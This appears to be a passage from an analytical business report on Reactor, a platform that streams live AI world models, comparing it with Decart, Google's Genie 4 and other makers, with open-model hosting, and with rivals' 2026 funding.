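Reactor says it can run world models that respond to a robot's actions, and its software can already pass each frame to a Python program and send commands back. But it lacks a suitable public model. Helios takes text and images, and LingBot takes movement keys, but a robot arm needs commands for each joint. Many robot control policies also need several camera views and the joint positions, which *ProWorld* was built to supply.

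Orbis has the same gap. Yin told Demaitre that it can show a robot arm doing something, but that its training data lacks descriptions as exact as "raise the arm 45 degrees". Visko wants to add such data and is looking for robotics partners. For now, Orbis is better suited to making footage of situations that are dangerous or expensive to stage.

A robotics company could instead use Reactor's tools for model makers to put its own world model on the platform. Reactor would handle hosting and streaming, but the company would still have to train the model and check it against real robots, which is most of the work needed for a reliable result.

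### Testing a robot and steering one

A simulated robot can wait for the next picture, but a real one keeps moving.

Telexistence's experiment shows how much delay can matter. The company tried DreamZero as a robot's control program, rather than as a simulated world for testing one. DreamZero, an Nvidia model with 14 billion parameters, predicts future camera images and chooses the robot's movements together. On an AWS machine with Nvidia B200 chips, each control step took about 583 milliseconds, even after the engineers had cut the number of denoising steps from 16 to 4. A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels about 12 centimetres in that time. If each control step produces a series of movements, the robot can carry them out while it waits for the next, but it can't respond promptly if a bottle slips.

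The team tested DreamZero in Genie Sim 3.0, a conventional simulator. The best version succeeded 45 per cent of the time in a task that involved picking up coloured blocks. A version trained on recordings of Telexistence's real robot scored zero. AWS traced this to noisy recordings and to differences between the robot and its simulated copy, including mismatched joints and scales. That score therefore doesn't show how the version would have performed on the real robot. A generated world could also give misleading results if its developers hadn't matched it to the robot.

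AWS also found that a policy could predict movements close to the recorded ones and still fail when it had to act on the results of its own movements. This is a reason to run the full test, in which the policy sees each new picture before it chooses again. The experiment did not involve Reactor, so it is better evidence of what such a customer would need than of demand for the service.

### Revenue, usage and retention

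Reactor has not published its revenue, its number of paying customers or the hours of video they generate. A first paying production customer by October is a modest milestone, and that customer's spending is unknown.

Sign-ups would be a poor measure of demand because Reactor gives away credits. At his talk, Ahres offered developers $75 worth, enough for about 12 hours of Helios at the May price. A small team could build and show a demonstration without paying.

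It is also unknown how many customers stay. Reactor has no subscription, so customers can stop using it without cancelling anything. The most useful evidence would be how much customers who joined in June, for example, were still spending in November, excluding free credits.

The May price allows a rough estimate of Reactor's potential revenue. To bring in $1 million a year from Helios, Reactor would need to bill for about 19 sessions running continuously. If it had 300 GPUs, each serving one paid Helios session every hour of the year, it would earn about $16 million. Some GPUs would sit idle, so actual revenue would be lower unless Reactor charged more for other models.

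## What are the alternatives to Reactor?

A developer who wants live AI video can buy it from a company that makes its own model, such as Decart or Google, or rent chips and run an open model. Decart probably sold live access to developers before Reactor launched. A general model host would be a third choice if it offered live sessions as well as finished clips.

### Was Reactor the first?

In May 2026, Reactor claimed that no platform existed to run these models in production or to "allow developers to build applications on top of them at global scale". Decart appears to have documented a live video interface over WebRTC by March of that year.

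In the September version of Decart's *Realtime API* documentation, a web page sends the user's camera feed to one of Decart's Lucy models, which returns an altered version. The user can ask for "Anime style", then request something else without reconnecting. As with Reactor, the page connects with a short-lived token. Some of these features may have been added after March, but if the March interface could already do this, Reactor's claim was wrong as worded.

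Lucy alters a webcam picture rather than generating a world the user can move through. Reactor didn't distinguish between the two in its release, and by July its own catalogue included SANA-Streaming, which does much the same job as Lucy.

Developers could also already use one kind of world model through an API, Marble, which World Labs opened to them in January, according to its *Announcing the World API* (2026). Marble returns finished 3D worlds, so its API doesn't contradict a claim about live video.

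Reactor's claim is stronger if it meant one platform for many makers' models. Decart's interface serves only Decart's models, while Reactor offered Helios and LingBot, which come from two unrelated groups. No earlier service is known to have streamed several makers' live models to outside developers. However, "global scale" was still largely an ambition, because Reactor's platform was in beta, with two public models and a default limit of five sessions per account.

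### Buying from the model's maker

Several companies now have live models, but most of them have shown previews or demonstrations without clearly opening live access to developers.

| Maker | Live product | Live access for developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Genie 4 | Open to paying accounts since 19 November |
| Decart | Lucy models | Open |
| Odyssey | Odyssey-3 | Interactive preview; developer access unconfirmed |
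| Runway | GWM Worlds 2 | Research preview; developer access unconfirmed |
| World Labs | Frameboy, a version of Atlas | Public demonstration; live use of own scenes in closed beta |

Google released Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers got access the next day (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). They can start a world from text, a picture or both. The user steers with the keyboard and can change the weather, lighting or objects by typing. The video is 720p at 24 frames per second, with stereo sound.

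On a fast connection, Genie 4 takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press and one to two seconds to respond to text. LingBot takes an estimated 0.63 to 1.26 seconds to respond to a key press, before any network delay, so a developer who buys from Google probably gets quicker controls. Genie 4 is also the successor to the model that came first in the first-person tests of *WorldRoamBench*.

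Genie 4 has severe restrictions, though. Google DeepMind serves it only from the United States, because the controls lag noticeably when the network round trip exceeds 150 milliseconds. An account can run two, five or ten sessions at once, depending on its payment tier. The picture is always landscape, the model can't take live camera video, and a user can't return to a world after the session ends.

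Genie 4 is also expensive. Google charges $17.50 per million tokens of video and sound, or about $6.05 a minute at roughly 240 tokens per frame. One minute of Genie 4 costs almost as much as an hour of Helios, which Reactor priced at $6.12 in May. Ten simultaneous sessions would cost $60.50 a minute. Genie 4 is sharper and more capable than Helios, but few developers could afford to let the public use it for free.

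Decart is closer to Reactor in how developers use it. Its SDK has some conveniences that Reactor's lacks. It automatically tries to reconnect up to five times after a network failure, whereas a Reactor application has to call the reconnect function itself. A developer can also let other people watch a session without letting them control it, which would suit a livestream. When moderation rejects a prompt, Decart returns an error to the application, while Reactor ends the whole session.

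Decart's SDK also measures what it calls glass-to-glass latency, the time between the camera capturing a frame and the altered frame appearing on the screen. It does this by marking each frame with its capture time. Reactor's SDK reports the network round trip but has no comparable measure for the full path. Decart's measure doesn't cover how long a new prompt takes to show its effect, which may be longer.

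The developer can use only Decart's models and pays in credits, and a session ends if the account runs out. Users' devices connect directly to Decart, so anyone who inspects the network traffic can see that it supplies the video. Decart's future is also now in some doubt because its three founders are due to move to Amazon. It still offered the live service on 1 December, but a customer planning a product for next year would want to know who will maintain the models.

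Veterans of self-driving cars founded Odyssey in 2023. *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's Odyssey-3 model came first in three of the categories in *WorldMark*. The Pro version also set a record of 66.1 on the physics test Physics-IQ Verified. In the October preview, people can walk around in first or third person and trigger events, but it is unclear whether developers can build on the live model.

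Runway, which sells AI video tools to film-makers, has a live model that produces 720p video at 24 frames per second. Users can direct any character by text, for example to swing a sword or answer a question. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (Runway, 2026) labels the model a research preview. Runway also released an open-weight version of its world model around the end of September, according to Shao, so other companies may be able to host that version.

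World Labs' newer model, Atlas, generates one frame at a time with precise control of the camera. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) introduces a demonstration that streams Atlas from cloud GPUs at up to 15 frames per second. Anyone can explore the scenes World Labs has chosen, but exploring their own scenes live requires access to the closed beta of another tool, Viewfinder. World Labs released developer APIs for Atlas on 12 November, but it's unclear whether they include live streaming. World Labs also admits that Frameboy is "not cheap" compared with rendering a scene on the user's own machine.

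### Do general model hosts offer live video?

General hosting services run models from many developers and usually charge for each image, clip or piece of text. In May, Lightspeed described the hosts for diffusion models as built around separate requests instead of continuous sessions. It is unclear whether any general host has since added a live service comparable to Reactor's.

A developer comparing hosts has to check whether a user can change the prompt after the first frames have appeared, and whether the same scene then continues. A host's list of models doesn't show this. Reactor runs Nvidia's LongLive 2 as a live model, for example, but the documentation for the free serving program SGLang groups it with models that make a fixed-length clip for each request. Another host could offer LongLive 2 and return only finished files.

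If a general host did offer this, its customers could use an existing account for text, pictures and live video, and pay one bill. Decart's live and batch models already use the same key, SDK and billing, which shows that one company can offer both kinds of service together. The price would probably depend on how long each session holds a GPU, because the host would have to reserve the chip, as Reactor does.

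Some hosts, such as Oxen.ai, rent whole GPUs by the hour. A developer can run a live model on one, but has to supply the session and streaming software.

### Running an open model on rented chips

Any developer who can rent suitable GPUs can take this route, provided the model's licence allows their use. The software is free. SGLang has a separate group of realtime models, including LingBot-World and Nvidia's SANA-WM. For these, it keeps a session open and stores the history between chunks. Nvidia's FlashDreams runs LingBot-World, OmniDreams and several live models based on Wan through one set of commands. LightX2V can also run LingBot-World.

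The developer gets full control, so nobody else sets a session limit, changes the model without warning or inspects users' prompts. A robotics company could also retrain the model to accept joint commands, which none of Reactor's public models does.

In return, the developer has to build most of what Reactor sells. A serving program can keep a scene in memory and generate the next chunk of video, but a public product also needs user accounts, a queue for busy periods, machines near its users, recovery after failures and some moderation. The developer also has to confirm that a faster program still produces the right picture. Nvidia supplies tests that compare six FlashDreams models with the original code, but developers have to run them by hand.

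Renting four H100s to run LingBot-World would cost about $14,000 for 30 days at Oxen.ai's February price, and they would serve one user at a time. That could suit a laboratory that runs simulations day and night, but not a small game with a few visitors each evening.

Robot developers can also use Nvidia's Isaac simulation tools and its Cosmos world models. FlashDreams runs one of the Cosmos models, the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict2.5, which produces a whole clip in a single pass. Such clips are useful as training footage, but a robot's actions can't change them partway through. To run a test that reacts to each movement, a developer would need to use a live model such as OmniDreams, which simulates driving, or train one for their robot.

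### Is there room for an independent platform?

One reason for developers to use Reactor is that the models change quickly. Its catalogue grew from one model in March to about ten by November, and a developer who had built on Helios in the spring might well prefer a different model by autumn. On Reactor, the developer could keep the same login, connection and billing and rewrite only the controls. TanStack's free library also gives programmers one interface to several companies' world models, but it doesn't host them, so someone else has to.

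Reactor's platform also helps small model makers such as Visko reach developers. Large companies need this help much less. Google already has developers on the Gemini API and keeps Genie for itself, and Odyssey has Amazon's help with both research and sales. Reactor may therefore end up offering open models and those of small companies, while some of the best models remain available only from their makers.

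Reactor would still have customers, because a maker that sells directly has little reason to offer a rival's model, even one that is better or cheaper for a particular job. Google's terms also show that owning a leading model doesn't solve the problem of serving it. A Japanese games studio that needs 50 simultaneous sessions close to its players can't get them from Genie 4's standard tiers. The studio would need a special agreement with Reactor too, but Reactor claims to have machines in Tokyo.

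The argument that serving is difficult is now weaker on speed. FlashDreams, which is free, made LingBot-World about three times as fast on H100s. Nvidia has a strong reason to keep giving such software away, because it makes its money from chips. Amazon says that Trainium's general-purpose design lets start-ups get high performance without much custom work, and that Odyssey tuned its model with minimal help. Amazon is advertising its own chip, and Odyssey's result was for training, so this doesn't show that live serving on Trainium is easy. But Reactor can't rely on faster code alone to stay ahead.

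Developers who run free software on rented GPUs still pay for the hours when the chips sit idle. A platform can use the same GPUs to serve one customer's users in the afternoon and another's in the evening, while two developers who each rent by the month pay for two sets. This seems to be the strongest argument for Reactor, especially for customers whose demand is small or irregular, but it depends on Reactor having enough customers in each region to keep the machines busy.

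However, any host can pool chips in this way, and most of Reactor's early models were open, so others could run them too. If a large general host added live sessions, it could offer LingBot-World to its existing customers the same week. Reactor would then have to compete on price, speed, location and reliability. Exclusive models would help, but it is not known whether Visko or any other maker has agreed to work only with Reactor.

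Nvidia and AWS both supply Reactor, and both could take business from it. Nvidia has its own world models and serving software, and a stake in Reactor. For now it benefits from every company that rents its GPUs, so it may prefer having many such customers to competing with them. AWS has more to gain from offering a live video service itself. It already rents out the machines, is buying Decart's optimisation software, and has millions of business customers. Reactor can run models on both companies' chips, which gives it some bargaining power on price, but it would still be renting from a competitor.

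### Where investors put their money

In 2026 investors put far more money into companies that make world models than into Reactor.

| Company | Business | Money in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion funding round, then an $8.2 billion sale to AMD | Sale completed |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | Raised in March |
| Emulate | World models | Up to $700 million | Talks reported in September; no deal confirmed |
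| Odyssey | World models | $310 million or $325 million | Announced in June |
| Embo | World models for robots | $110 million | Announced on 23 November |
| Reactor | Platform for running live models | $74 million in total, including the 2025 seed round | Latest investors announced in October |

These sums don't measure how much each business is worth. A company that trains models needs a lot of computing power before it has anything to sell, so it has to raise more than a company that runs other people's models. Valuations would make a fairer comparison, but Reactor hasn't published one.

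AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. The sale is now complete, and World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li has become AMD's chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). AMD and Nvidia had both invested in World Labs' $1 billion round, on which Latham & Watkins (2026) advised AMD. AMD and World Labs were already working together to run World Labs' models on AMD's GPUs (AMD, *Investing in World Labs*, 2026).

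AMD plans to have the World Labs researchers work with its engineers on hardware, software and systems, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Singal (2026), in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, sees the purchase as a way to narrow Nvidia's lead a little. The price therefore reflects what a research team is worth to a chip company and is little guide to what developers will pay for live video. The purchase also points to a risk for Reactor, since a leading model maker can be bought by a company with its own reasons to decide where the models run.

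Odyssey's funding round valued the company at $1.45 billion, but the amount raised is uncertain. Odyssey reported $310 million in its 17 June release, while *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation* (Cameron, 2026), a post by one of the founders, gives $325 million. The post also names two investors missing from the release, Nvidia and Axiom, whose money may account for the difference. Nvidia's inclusion supports The Irish Times' report that it took part and weakens the account in The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia’s money* (2026), which treats the round as a turn away from Nvidia.

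Emulate, a British company, is a more tentative alternative. Three former members of Google DeepMind's world-model team founded it in August, including Jack Parker-Holder, a lead researcher on Genie 3. A month later it was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg. The *Financial Times* put the company's value before the investment at $3.7 billion, and Bloomberg put it at $3 billion. The terms were not final, and the company does not appear to have announced a deal since.

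Lightspeed was due to lead that round with Index Ventures. If the deal goes through, Reactor's main investor will also own part of a company that could supply Reactor with a model or compete with it by selling directly to customers. Nvidia has also invested in both Reactor and model makers such as World Labs, Odyssey and Embo (2026), whose team includes researchers behind Dreamer and Diffusion Forcing. Neither firm's investments suggest that it expects platforms to win at the makers' expense, or the reverse.

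Amazon agreed to pay $7.5 billion for Decart's software and staff, the largest sum for the kind of work that Reactor does. The price suggests that skill in running live models cheaply can be worth a great deal, at least to a cloud company that needs to keep its chips in use. But Amazon is also Reactor's preferred cloud provider, and it will now have less need to pay anyone else for that skill.
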